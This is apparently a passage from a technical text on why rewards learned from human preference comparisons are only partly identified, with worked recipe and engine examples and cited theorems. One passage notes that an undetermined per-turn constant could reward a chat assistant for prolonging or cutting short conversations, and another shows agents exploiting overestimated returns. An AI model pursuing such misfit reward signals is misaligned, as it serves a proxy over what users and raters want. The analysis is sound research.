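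Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through a case with numbers from Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Such a model still implies a reward, which one can calculate from how far training moved its choice probabilities. Rawat's example has an owner who decides whether to keep or replace an engine, with low or high mileage as the starting point:

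| Mileage | Action | True reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.5 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.5 | −0.40 |

Within each mileage level, the gap between keeping and replacing is the same in both columns, 1.5 for low and 0.7 for high. Keeping a low-mileage engine is truly worth 0.8 more than keeping a high-mileage one, but its implied reward is slightly lower. The implied rewards therefore give the right answer about whether to keep or replace an engine, but someone who used them to decide between buying a low-mileage and a high-mileage engine would choose wrongly.

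How often raters prefer AA after one prompt to BB after another determines the difference between the two prompts' offsets. With n starting points, n − 1 such comparisons are enough if together they connect every starting point. These comparisons are awkward to answer, because a person asked whether a good poem beats a good tax calculation may be judging the requests more than the replies. A designer can avoid them by assuming that some option, such as giving no reply, is worth the same after every prompt, and having raters compare it with the other replies to each prompt. That assumption is doubtful, since giving no reply is worse after an urgent medical question than after a request for a limerick.

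A designer who only needs good behaviour from each start can avoid the problem by never using the constants. Frye and Feige train the policy directly to predict which of two actions a person prefers in the same state. Adding a constant to both actions' scores multiplies both terms of the choice formula by the same factor, which cancels, so the constant doesn't affect the trained policy.

### Shared prefixes

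Suppose the agent again chooses the first unit, while raters still compare only AA with AB and BA with BB. These comparisons leave the same constant free, but the agent now chooses which piece it ends up in. With 4 added to both B histories, AA is worth 3 and BB is worth 6, so the agent chooses BB, starting with ounces, and gets a true return of 2. Any constant above 1 would make it prefer BB to AA, since BB's true return is only 1 lower.

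The second action is still correct, because the agent repeats its first action, whichever it was. In general, comparing only trajectories that share a prefix leaves the value of reaching that prefix undetermined. In the ten-step tree, suppose raters compare only trajectories that differ in just the last action. The 1,024 trajectories then form 512 pairs with no comparisons between pairs, so the data identify 512 differences, one for each sequence of first nine actions. A reward model can fit these data perfectly and still lead the agent to take any of those sequences.

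This problem arises in Rawat's engine example as soon as the owner makes more than one decision. Keeping the engine adds mileage, so today's action affects tomorrow's starting point, and the constants for low and high mileage become rewards for reaching those levels. His calculation treats each mileage level separately and does not solve the decision problem over time.

#### Final replies in a conversation

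Multi-turn chat has the same structure when raters read a conversation and compare two candidates for the assistant's last reply. Everything before that reply, including the assistant's earlier messages, is a shared prefix. Suppose the assistant can either ask a clarifying question or guess what the user meant. Raters can identify the better final reply after the question and the better one after the guess, but these comparisons don't show whether asking was better than guessing. Each possible answer from the user also creates a separate prefix with its own constant, and the assistant's first message influences which answer the user gives.

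Whether this affects training depends on how developers use the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, observe that systems such as ChatGPT and DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow learned rewards for a sequential task but were then trained as if each reply were an isolated decision, with a discount factor of zero. This treats every conversation so far as a starting point that the assistant did not choose, so the constants are harmless. But the assistant also gets no credit for an early message that makes a later one better.

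If a developer adds up the rewards over all turns, the sum includes a constant per turn that comparisons of final replies cannot determine, because both candidates come after the same number of turns. A positive constant rewards the assistant for prolonging the conversation, and a negative one rewards it for ending the conversation sooner. A constant per word is less of a worry, because the two candidates usually differ in length, so raters' choices between long and short replies determine it.

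Knox and colleagues suggest that if raters judge by regret, the fitted function is the advantage of each action, meaning how much worse it is than the best action available at that point. The best action then scores 0 after every history, which removes the free constant at each one. In the recipe example, A and B score 0 and −1 at the first step, 0 and −2 after an A, and −2 and 0 after a B. Apart from a constant of 3 at the first step, these are the rewards that earlier led a short-sighted agent to choose AA, so picking the highest score at every step is optimal. The function also yields the right policy with any discount factor.

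This requires raters to compare first actions as well as last ones, and to judge them by the best continuation that could follow. If raters compare only final replies, setting the best reply after each prefix to 0 makes all prefixes equally good. The cook would then have no reason to prefer either grams or ounces at the start, and choosing at random would give an average of 2.5, while the optimum is 3.

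Fitted scores also rarely have a maximum of exactly 0. Knox and colleagues find that using them as rewards causes problems only when the maximum differs from 0 in at least one state, and that the harm depends on the best loop, a path that returns to its starting state. If the loop's total reward is positive, the agent can repeat it forever. Extra turns with slightly positive scores add up in the same way in a conversation, even though it never returns to an earlier history.

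#### Joining the branches

In the recipe example, one extra comparison between the two branches removes the constant. If raters choose AA over BB 73% of the time, adding 4 points to the B histories no longer fits the data. Given exact probabilities, any pair with one trajectory from each branch would work. For a conversation, this means showing raters two whole conversations that diverge at an earlier reply, because raters who saw only the two earlier replies would judge them without knowing what they lead to.

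Frye and Feige's training procedure, called maturation, produces such comparisons in a convenient order. The agent first learns from one-step clips. It then records pairs of two-step clips that begin in the same state with different first actions, and ends each clip with the action it has already learned is best. In the recipe example, the one-step clips would compare A with B after each first unit, and the two-step clips would compare AA with BB. Each further stage adds one step to the clips.

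The procedure was tested on a simulated garden where an agent waters plants for ten steps. A program stood in for the human rater, and its own strategy watered about two plants per episode. After 1,000 comparisons at each clip length, the agent performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, which watered more than five plants. The rater only had to recognise a better result when the clip was long enough to show it, and did not need to know a better strategy itself.

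Carried out for every history in the ten-step tree, the procedure needs only the minimum of 1,023 comparisons.

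## Unknown scale and order-only comparisons

So far, every conversion of choice probabilities into returns has relied on a known inverse temperature β, which nobody observes directly. A rater who cares ten times as much as another about every difference in return, but whose β is one tenth as large, makes each choice with the same probability. If raters never make a mistake, their answers show which of two trajectories is better, but not by how much.

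### A multiplier on every return

Take any positive number α and any constant c. Replacing every return G by αG + c, and β by β/α, leaves the log-odds as they were:

(β/α) [(αG(τ) + c) − (αG(τ′) + c)] = β [G(τ) − G(τ′)].

With β unknown, comparisons on a connected graph therefore determine returns only up to a positive multiple and an added constant. In the recipe example, returns of 3, 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 predict the same six probabilities as returns of 30, 20, 10 and 0 with β = 0.1. Rescaling doesn't change the ratios between differences in return, so AA's return still exceeds AB's by twice as much as it exceeds BB's.

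On the history tree, the multiplier applies to every step's reward, which adds one free direction to those that come from potentials. The number of free directions rises from three to four (out of six) in the recipe example, and from 1,023 to 1,024 (out of 2,046) in the ten-step tree.

An agent that only maximises expected return behaves the same either way. Its expected return under any policy becomes αJ(π) + c, and since α is positive, the policies keep their order in any environment. Only the size of the gaps between policies is meaningless unless α is known.

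Knox and colleagues leave β out of most of their formulas because changing it has the same effect as rescaling the reward. This sets β to 1, which fixes the unit of reward. Each fitted difference then equals the true difference times the raters' actual β, so careless raters produce small fitted rewards.

### When the return competes with something else

The unit matters when the agent weighs the return against a quantity measured in some other way. Suppose any recipe with grams requires a kitchen scale, and fetching it subtracts 0.5 points. AA is then worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and BB is worth 2, so the cook should choose AA. If the fitted returns are a tenth of the true ones, the agent values AA at 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and BB at 0.2, so it chooses BB. It makes this mistake for any α below 0.5.

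Adding two fitted rewards causes the same problem. Suppose a second group of raters values BB at 2 and every other recipe at 0, so the true totals are 3 for AA and 4 for BB. If the second group answers less consistently, with β = 0.4, but a designer fits both groups with β = 1, the second group's fitted value for BB shrinks to 0.8. The totals become 3 and 2.8, and AA wrongly ranks above BB. The second group loses influence because it answers less consistently, even though its preferences are just as strong.

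A third case is the penalty for departing from a reference policy, which keeps a trained language model close to the model it started from. Let p₀(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the reference policy and p(τ) its probability under the new one. The agent maximises

Σ p(τ) G(τ) − λ Σ p(τ) ln(p(τ) / p₀(τ)),

where λ is the price of departing and the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. If the agent can choose any distribution over trajectories, the best one is

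p*(τ) = p₀(τ) exp(G(τ)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(τ) exp(G(τ)/λ) over all trajectories. To see why, solve this formula for G(τ) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes λ ln Z minus λ times the divergence of p from p*. This is largest when p = p*, where the divergence is zero.

Adding a constant to every return multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels, and potentials cancel because only complete returns appear. The multiplier α does not cancel. With λ = 1 and a reference policy that picks the four recipes equally often, the trained policy depends heavily on it:

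| Multiplier α | AA | BB | AB | BA | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% | 1.62 |
| 1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 2.49 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.00 |

Multiplying the returns by α has the same effect as dividing λ by α. Retuning λ for each fitted reward therefore compensates for the unknown scale, but reusing an old λ may produce a policy that barely differs from the reference or one that is far from it. A designer can also avoid the problem by capping the divergence instead of penalizing it. For every α, the policy in the middle row has the highest return among those whose divergence is at most 0.44.

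The formula needs a deterministic environment or a single decision, as Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, point out. Suppose the cook can have BB for certain or let a fair coin decide between AA and BA, and the reference policy picks each option half the time. With λ = 1, the formula asks for AA 56% of the time and BA 3% of the time, which no fair coin will deliver. The agent can choose only its actions, so its policy after history h is

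π(a | h) ∝ π₀(a | h) exp(Q(h, a)/λ),

where Q(h, a) is the expected reward still to come, minus later penalties. The certain option has Q = 2 and the coin toss has Q = 1.5, so the agent takes the certain option 62% of the time. Skalse and colleagues treat the version with a bonus for randomness, which amounts to an even-handed reference policy. In their Theorem 3.3, potentials leave that policy unchanged, but a multiplier does not.

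The same issue can arise when fitting a reward. If the training loss contains another term, such as a penalty on large rewards, rescaling the reward changes that term too. Knox and colleagues note that β is then useful as a separate setting.

To fix the reward scale relative to a penalty, raters have to judge the reward and the penalty in the same question. If they choose AA over BB with log-odds of 1, and AA with the trip to fetch the scale over BB with log-odds of 0.5, then the trip lowers the reward by half of AA's lead over BB, for any β.

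### Answers without noise

In the limit of large β, raters are noiseless. They always pick the trajectory with the higher return and split evenly only on ties. Comparisons among finitely many trajectories then reveal only the order of the returns, however often raters answer. When rewards may depend on history, every set of returns in that order remains possible, because a reward at the last step can give each trajectory any return.

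The order of the returns is not always enough to determine the optimal policy. BB for certain is worth 2, and a coin toss between AA and BA is worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so the certain option is better. Changing AA's second-step reward to 9 raises its return from 3 to 10. The order is still AA, BB, AB, BA, so noiseless raters answer every question as before. But the coin toss is now worth 5, so the optimal policy takes it. The coin toss is better whenever AA's return is above 4.

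Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.11 that noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories cannot detect at least three kinds of change to a Markov reward. These are adding potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, multiplying the reward by a positive constant, and changing the reward on unreachable transitions. They note that some environments allow other undetectable changes, and they leave the full characterization open. For history-dependent rewards on a finite tree, two reward functions produce the same noiseless comparisons exactly when some increasing function maps the returns of one to the returns of the other. One reward can then be converted into the other by changing the reward on the last step of each trajectory until the returns match, and then applying potential shaping.

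Such a distortion cannot change the optimal policy when the environment is deterministic and the agent knows where it starts. A policy's expected return is then an average over trajectories that the agent could have chosen with certainty, so it cannot exceed the best of them. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when every trajectory it produces has the highest return available from its starting point, and an increasing function keeps the highest trajectories highest. This applies to a chatbot writing a single reply, since it picks every word. In a longer conversation, the chatbot doesn't control the user's answers, just as the agent doesn't control the coin.

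Even without a coin, a hidden starting point breaks the guarantee. For the cook who cannot see the first unit, which is grams 60% of the time, always choosing A averages 1.8 and always choosing B averages 1.4. Lowering AA from 3 to 2.1 keeps the order of the trajectories but reduces the average for always choosing A to 1.26, so always choosing B looks better. The guarantee also covers only the best policies. An agent that never reaches the optimum may prefer a random mixture of AA and BA to BB, or the reverse, depending on the distortion. Skalse and colleagues recommend preserving the whole order of policies because practical algorithms often stop short of the best one.

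Learning the full order also takes many comparisons. Drago and colleagues show that for a Markov reward, a learner that chooses each question based on earlier answers must, in the worst case, sort the state-action pairs at every step, and that skipping questions can leave an arbitrarily large error. With history-dependent rewards, it must sort whole trajectories. Sorting the 1,024 trajectories of the ten-step tree takes nearly 8,800 noiseless answers in the worst case. If the environment is deterministic, a knockout tournament finds the best trajectory with 1,023 answers.

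### Asking about gambles

Even raters who never make mistakes can reveal the sizes of return differences if they compare lotteries, which are gambles with stated odds. Suppose they choose between BB for certain and a lottery that gives AA with probability p and BA otherwise. Under the true returns, they are indifferent when 3p = 2, so p = 2/3. If the return of AA is raised to 10, they are indifferent at p = 0.2. Each answer can halve the range of p that contains the point of indifference, so ten answers locate it to within a thousandth.

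A second series of questions, with AB as the certain option, gives p = 1/3. This value and the one for BB show where the two recipes' returns fall between the best and the worst, which determines all four returns up to a scale factor and an added constant. The ten-step tree requires 1,022 such values.

For Markov rewards, Theorem 3.12 of Skalse and colleagues shows that preferences over lotteries determine the reward up to potentials with one shared starting value, a positive multiple, and changes on unreachable transitions. The proof uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that such preferences fix a utility function up to a positive multiple and a constant. Those two changes to the returns correspond exactly to the listed changes to the reward. Bradley-Terry comparisons with an unknown β leave the same ambiguity, so lottery comparisons can replace noisy ones, but raters must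 then judge lotteries by expected value.

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of segments of any one length always lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. This is a weaker requirement than recovering a unique reward function. They use a gamble to prove (Theorem 3.2) that the usual partial-return model, in which raters sum rewards over a segment, is not identifiable when answers are noiseless.

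In their stochastic example, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action has an expected value of 0.5 if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9. Noiseless raters rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so these rankings cannot show which action is optimal.

Raters who judge by regret would answer differently in the two cases. With a prize of 11, they would rate winning and losing equally, and both above the safe action, because both followed from the right decision. Knox and colleagues prove that this model passes their test even without noise, because the segments with zero regret rank highest and together contain every optimal action. But the model assumes that raters prefer a loss of 10 to a safe 0 whenever the odds were favourable, so raters have to know the odds and ignore the outcome. A simpler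 form of regret that scores the outcome actually seen has the same weakness as summed rewards.

### What shorter clips add

The other example is deterministic, and comparisons fail in it because raters see clips instead of complete trajectories. An agent can leave the starting state directly, or go to a neighbouring state and leave from there. In one version, leaving directly has a reward of −10 and every other step has a reward of −4, so the detour totals −8 and is optimal. In the second version, every other step has a reward of −6, so the detour totals −12 and leaving directly is optimal. Raters who compare one-step clips without noise give the same answers in both versions, because leaving directly has a lower reward than any other step in each.

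Knox and colleagues extend the construction to clips of any fixed length by making the detour one step longer than the clip. A single comparison of the two complete routes would show which is better. Noise in the answers to clip comparisons would not be enough, because adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change how equal-length clips compare.

Comparing clips of every length, including empty ones, reveals considerably more. Suppose noiseless raters compare all clips from the recipe example and know which unit came first whenever they judge a second step. Ties with the empty clip identify every reward of zero. The remaining rewards are x for a first A and y for repeating the first unit, and the raters' answers show that y is the same after A and after B and larger than x. AA is then worth x + y, BB is worth y, and BA is worth 0, so an equal chance of AA or BA is worth (x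 + y)/2, which is less than y. A certain BB is therefore better than that gamble, and the raters' answers rule out the distortion that raised AA to 10.

Clip comparisons do not determine the better option in other gambles. AB for certain is worth x, and an equal chance of BB or BA is worth y/2. These are equal under the true rewards, x = 1 and y = 2. With x still 1, the gamble is better if y = 3 and the certain option is better if y = 1.5, but raters answer every question about clips the same way for all three values of y.

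Theorem 3.10 of Skalse and colleagues limits this remaining freedom for Markov rewards. Noiseless comparisons of all possible segments never determine the reward's positive scale or the rewards for impossible transitions. They always determine which possible transitions have zero reward and how the rewards for possible transitions rank. What else they determine depends on the environment. With one state and two actions worth 1 and 1 + γ, taking the smaller reward twice exactly ties with taking the larger one once, which fixes the ratio of the rewards and leaves only the scale unknown. If the only rewarded step leads to a state where nothing more happens, any positive reward for that step gives the same comparison results.

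### If the assumed noise curve is wrong

Raters' mistakes reveal the size of a gap in return only because the Bradley-Terry model assigns an error rate to each gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends on the precise form of the noise and fails for many other forms. Changing the noise curve, the function that turns a return difference into a choice probability, therefore tests this dependence.

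Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that comparisons can leave the optimal policy undetermined even when only two curves are possible and all the probabilities are known exactly. Their example has three outcomes. Raters prefer the best to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry curve fits these probabilities with returns of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve that rises in a straight line and then flattens fits them equally well with returns of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

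Now let the agent choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. The Bradley-Terry returns value the gamble at −0.024, so the certain outcome is better. The other returns value it at +0.005, so the gamble is better. (The published proof attaches the 39% to the best outcome, and both sets of returns then favour the certain one. The argument works with the percentages exchanged.)

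Comparing more trajectories can show that the assumed curve is wrong. Suppose the second curve is the right one, and raters also compare trajectories whose returns are 0.1 apart, so that each beats the one below it with the same probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a gap of three steps must be 1.5 times the log-odds for a gap of two. The observed log-odds are 1.386 and 0.847, a ratio of 1.64, so the model doesn't fit. If the trajectories' returns cover their range finely enough, the probabilities determine both the curve and the returns, except for the scale and the constant.

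Ignoring random answers when fitting a reward function can lead the agent to choose the worse option. Suppose one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, but the designer's model leaves out the random answers. Raters then prefer one trajectory to another at most about 95% of the time, so the fitted gap between two directly compared trajectories can't exceed about 2.9. Let the true returns be 10 for AA, 2 for BB and 0 for BA, with raters comparing AA and BB only with BA. With BA fixed at 0, the fitted returns are 2.94 for AA and 1.68 for BB. An agent choosing between BB for certain and a coin toss between AA and BA takes BB, because the toss has a fitted expected return of only 1.47. The toss's true expected return is 5, compared with 2 for BB.

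If every trajectory is compared with the same fixed trajectory, a wrong curve still preserves their order, because it stretches or squeezes each gap without reversing any. Chains of comparisons may not preserve it. Let the true returns be 10 for AA, 4 for BB, 2 for AB and 0 for BA. Raters compare AA with BA directly, but they link BB to BA only through AB, in two steps of 2 points each. Each step has a fitted gap of 1.68, so BB comes out at 3.36, ahead of AA at 2.94. The agent then chooses BB and gets a true return of 4 instead of 10, even in a deterministic environment. The wrong model fits these comparisons perfectly because they contain no loop. Comparing AA with BB as well would reveal the error.

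Noise also has to be frequent enough to measure. With β = 10 in the recipe example, raters choose BB over AA about once in 22,000 comparisons, so any realistic data set shows only the order. Wang and colleagues' guarantee for learning from comparisons requires a known curve with a minimum slope, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of that slope. For the Bradley-Terry curve, the slope can shrink exponentially with the length of the episode.

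Zhang and Ying's algorithm doesn't use the curve. It changes the policy slightly in a random direction, shows raters batches of trajectories from the old and new policies, and takes a majority vote. If the new policy wins, the algorithm moves the policy in that direction; otherwise, it moves it in the opposite direction. It uses only the winner of each vote. The return can be any function of the trajectory, so the method allows history-dependent rewards, but it assumes that raters respond to the average return of each batch.

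The batches do the work that stated odds do in a lottery. Suppose a gamble gives a return of 30 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 3, and the alternative is 2 for certain. In noiseless comparisons of single trajectories, the gamble loses nine times in ten, and a majority vote rejects it. In batches of ten, its average beats 2 whenever at least one trajectory pays off, which happens 65% of the time, and the vote goes the right way. (The paper's guarantee assumes a smooth curve with some noise near zero, but averaging works in the same way there.)

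The smallest difference in expected return that such votes reliably detect is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Zhang and Ying concede that people may be unable to average over large batches. They prove only that the policy reaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the optimum.

### A separate noise level for each reply

Raters disagree about some replies more than others. The Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two returns. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that gives each reply a mean reward r and its own standard deviation s. A rater's opinion of a reply is a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the rater prefers the reply with the higher draw. The probability of preferring reply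 1 to reply 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves this unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the means. Means that differ by 1 with spreads of 1 give a preference of 76%, and so do means that differ by 2 with spreads of 2. Fixing the noise, as the Bradley-Terry model does, leaves only the constant free, so learning the noise brings back the unknown scale. With only a few replies, even more is free. Three replies have six unknown numbers and supply three probabilities.

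The remedy uses judgements of single replies. Raters say whether each reply clears a low threshold τ₁ and whether it clears a higher one, τ₂. If the fractions who say yes are q₁ and q₂, let z₁ and z₂ be the points where Φ takes those values. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

With thresholds of 1 and 2, a reply that clears them 97.7% and 84.1% of the time has z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, which gives s = 1 and r = 3. The gap between the thresholds sets the unit. A single threshold would set only a zero point, so doubling both the spread and the distance from that threshold would leave every answer the same.

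In simulations, the method recovered the means and the spreads. It also outperformed the alternatives on four data sets in which annotators disagree. But existing data sets rarely contain threshold judgements, so Fang and colleagues generated them from the scores of another reward model or of a language model acting as judge. The unit therefore comes from those scores. A designer who wants to weigh the reward against a burden on people would still need people to make the threshold judgements, with thresholds stated in terms of that burden.

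## Histories that nobody compared

A trajectory that never appears in a comparison can have any return. If the reward can depend on history, no other trajectory shares the reward for this trajectory's last step, so changing that reward changes only its return. In the comparison graph, the trajectory is a vertex with no edges, and like any disconnected component, it adds one free constant.

Suppose a fitted reward adds c to the return of one uncompared trajectory τ*. Each policy's expected return then changes by c times the probability that the policy produces τ*. Once c is large enough, the best policy makes τ* as likely as possible. In a deterministic environment, any uncompared trajectory the agent can produce can therefore become optimal. A large negative c makes the agent avoid τ*, even if raters would have preferred it to every other trajectory.

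### The recipe example without BB

Suppose raters compare AA, AB and BA with one another but never see BB. With BA set to 0, their choices fix AA at 3 and AB at 1. A history-dependent reward can give BB a return of either 100 or 1 and still fit the data perfectly. If it gives 100, the agent writes BB and gets a true return of 2, but if it gives 1, the agent writes AA and gets 3.

A step-specific Markov reward, which depends on the present action and the step number, leaves no such freedom. It requires AA + BB = AB + BA, so

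BB = 1 + 0 − 3 = −2.

After a first A, raters value a second A 2 points more than a second B. The Markov reward applies the same gap after a first B, where raters actually value a second B 2 points more. It therefore predicts that they would choose BA over BB 88% of the time, but they would choose BB 88% of the time.

The data cannot reveal this error. Three trajectories give two differences in return, and the Markov reward has two differences to adjust, one per step, so it can fit any answers. The earlier check that exposed the history-dependence needs the returns of all four trajectories.

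Here the mistake doesn't change the agent's choice, because AA is still the best trajectory. But if AA were the trajectory that raters never saw, the Markov reward would give it 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and the agent would choose BB instead.

### How quickly the gaps grow

Two states and two actions give four state-action pairs, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible ten-step trajectories. If the reward is unrestricted, connecting them all takes 1,048,575 comparisons, even if each comparison returns an exact probability. With the step-specific Markov reward that Drago and colleagues assume, it takes H(SA − 1) = 30 comparisons, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

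With noiseless answers, a learner that chooses its questions as it goes faces the sorting task described earlier. If someone must fix all the questions in advance, every two state-action pairs at the same step need a comparison, because two neighbours in the order could otherwise be the wrong way round. Applying the same reasoning to whole trajectories gives the right-hand column:

| Answers | Step-specific Markov reward | Unrestricted reward |
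|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 30 | 1,048,575 |
| Noiseless, questions chosen as answers arrive | 50 | about 19.5 million |
| Noiseless, questions fixed in advance | 60 | about 550 billion |

These counts are worst-case minimums. The noiseless Markov figures cover only the order within each step. Ranking whole trajectories can also require knowing whether a gain at one step outweighs a loss at another.

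Raters give single answers, so estimating each preference probability takes many of them. The standard error of log-odds estimated from n answers is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the preference. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 400 answers when p is 50% and about 2,100 when p is 95%. At 400 answers per comparison, the Markov reward requires 12,000 answers and the unrestricted one about 420 million. Drago and colleagues therefore score a set of questions by its smallest p(1 − p), and their algorithm looks for questions on which raters are nearly undecided.

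The four pairs are also a tiny example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a language model has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token replies.

Leaving out even one necessary question can be costly. In their Theorem 4.3, Drago and colleagues take a set of noiseless questions with none to spare and remove the one that compares τ with τ′. In some task, the remaining answers then fit either order. If rewards range from 0 to 10, a learner can return nearly 10 for the one and nearly 0 for the other when the truth is the opposite. The guarantee on the reward is then no better than it would be with no answers at all. (The theorem states the error as a Hausdorff distance, which measures how far a member of one set can lie from the nearest member of the other, and equates it with the whole range. By the paper's own definition it is half the range, because rewards just below and just above 5 fit the correct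 order and lie within about 5 of every other reward. The difference between the returned reward and the true one can still be the whole range.)

The theorem concerns the accuracy of the reward, and a policy may still perform well when the reward is wrong. For example, confusing two poor trajectories does not affect the performance of an agent that chooses neither.

### What fills the gaps

Every fitted model assigns some return to trajectories that were never compared. That return depends on the model's form and on how training chooses among equally good fits. The table shows four models that exactly reproduce the comparisons of AA, AB and BA, with BA's return set to 0. The penalties in the middle two rows are so small that they affect only what the comparisons don't determine.

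| Model | Return of BB |
|---|---|
| A reward for each action at each step | −2 |
| A reward for each history, with a slight penalty on large rewards | 0.57 |
| A score for each complete recipe, with a slight penalty on large scores | 1.33 |
| One reward for starting with grams and one for repeating the unit | 2 |

The middle two models can represent the same returns, but they give BB different scores because one penalizes scores and the other penalizes per-step rewards. The penalty on scores gives BB the average score of the other three recipes, 4/3. The penalty on per-step rewards sets the reward for the second step of BB to zero, so BB is worth whatever the first B earns. Only the last model is right, because its builder already knew what the raters cared about.

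Errors on trajectories that nobody compared matter more than their average size suggests, because an agent searches for high returns. In the ten-step task, suppose raters have compared 10,000 trajectories, and the best of these has a true return of 3. Suppose the other 1,038,576 all have a true return of 0, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The model then scores about 1,400 of them above 3, and the highest at about 4.9. An agent that maximises the fitted return picks the highest-scoring trajectory and gets a true return of 0.

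A designer can catch such mistakes by repeatedly showing raters the agent's chosen trajectory alongside the best one known and refitting the model. If each refit corrects only the agent's trajectory, this takes about 1,400 rounds instead of a million. But this method removes only overestimates. If the model scores an excellent trajectory too low, the agent never produces it, so raters never see it.

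Rawat measured such a gap in the engine example, where the learner observes rewards directly instead of inferring them from comparisons. The log held forty records of each of three decisions but none of replacing a high-mileage engine. Rawat used two methods to estimate the long-run value of each decision. Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly fits values to the logged rewards plus the estimated value of what follows. Conservative Q-learning does the same but lowers its estimates for actions missing from the log.

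| Mileage | Action | True value | Fitted Q-iteration | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 5.35 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Low | Replace | 4.31 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| High | Keep | 4.08 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| High | Replace (not in the log) | 4.31 | 0.00 | −2.78 |

The methods agree on everything in the log. Their estimates for the decision missing from the log differ by 2.78, and neither is close to the true value. Both methods include a tiny penalty on large estimates. That penalty alone produces the 0 in the last row, and without it the conservative estimate would fall without limit. Both methods then keep a high-mileage engine, although replacing it is worth 0.23 more.

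The gap also makes the estimates for decisions that are in the log 1.7 to 2.1 too low. These estimates would be correct for an owner who never replaces a high-mileage engine. Keeping one forever earns 0.2 per period, which adds up to 2 with a discount factor of 0.9.

In a larger simulation, Rawat trained several methods to price perishable stock from 500 logged episodes. Fitted Q-iteration earned 24.7% of the optimal return, which Rawat attributes to inflated estimates for actions outside the data. Three methods that guard against this error earned 92% to 93%, and copying the logged behaviour earned 96.8%. The log came from a good pricing rule, which favours copying. The safeguards also need tuning. A stronger penalty in conservative Q-learning made it repeat the logged action in most situations, and Rawat notes that the right strength can vary between problems by orders of magnitude.

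### A new environment

If only the transition probabilities change, moving reward between steps is still harmless, as shown earlier. The returns learned from comparisons also remain valid, so a designer can calculate expected returns under the new probabilities without asking raters again.

Data that reveal only expected rewards do not transfer in this way. The earlier coin toss was worth 2 for heads and 0 for tails. With a fair coin, rewards of 102 for heads and −100 for tails have the same average, so an expert who maximises expected return behaves identically under both. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first pair averages 1.4 and the second 41.4. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that any reward can be replaced by one that has the same expected values in the old environment and, wherever the transition probabilities have changed, any chosen expected values in the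 new one. Comparisons of complete trajectories rule this out for outcomes that raters have judged, because a difference of 202 rather than 2 between heads and tails would show in their choices.

Trajectory comparisons do not rule out any return for an outcome that could not occur when the comparisons were made. Suppose the recipe software used to reject recipes written entirely in ounces, and an update allows them. That makes the history BB reachable, and its return is whatever the model happened to assign.

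A new environment can also make a previously harmless error matter. Suppose users write the first quantity, always in ounces, and the agent chooses only the second unit. An agent with the step-specific Markov reward compares 0 for BA with −2 for BB and chooses BA. The wrong value for BB made no difference while the agent could start with grams, but now the agent loses 2 points because of it.

Redistributing reward between steps is no longer harmless when a new branch is added to the tree. Under the moved rewards from the earlier example, choosing B (ounces) first adds 4 points, and the second step subtracts them. Suppose a new kitchen also offers cups as the second unit, and a designer who knows this choice deserves no reward sets its reward to 0 by hand. Ounces followed by cups then totals 4, more than the 3 for AA, although its true return is 0. The subtraction was built into the second-step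 rewards for A and B, and the reward for cups doesn't include it. Having raters compare the whole new recipe with an old one avoids the problem.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that when two environments have very different reachable states, no guarantee is possible and the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some fits over others. They suggest combining data from several environments. Drago and colleagues instead aim for a reward that is accurate for every state-action pair, including those the optimal policy never visits, so that it stays accurate when moved from simulation to the real world. They accept that this takes more questions than finding a good policy for one environment. If a Markov reward is accurate for every pair at every step, it is also accurate for every new combination of pairs. This doesn't hold for a reward on histories,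 because each new combination is a new history.

### Choosing when compatible rewards disagree

Most methods pick one of the compatible rewards more or less arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss. Let F be the set of compatible rewards, and let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. Their choice is the x that minimises

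max L(r, x), taken over all r in F.

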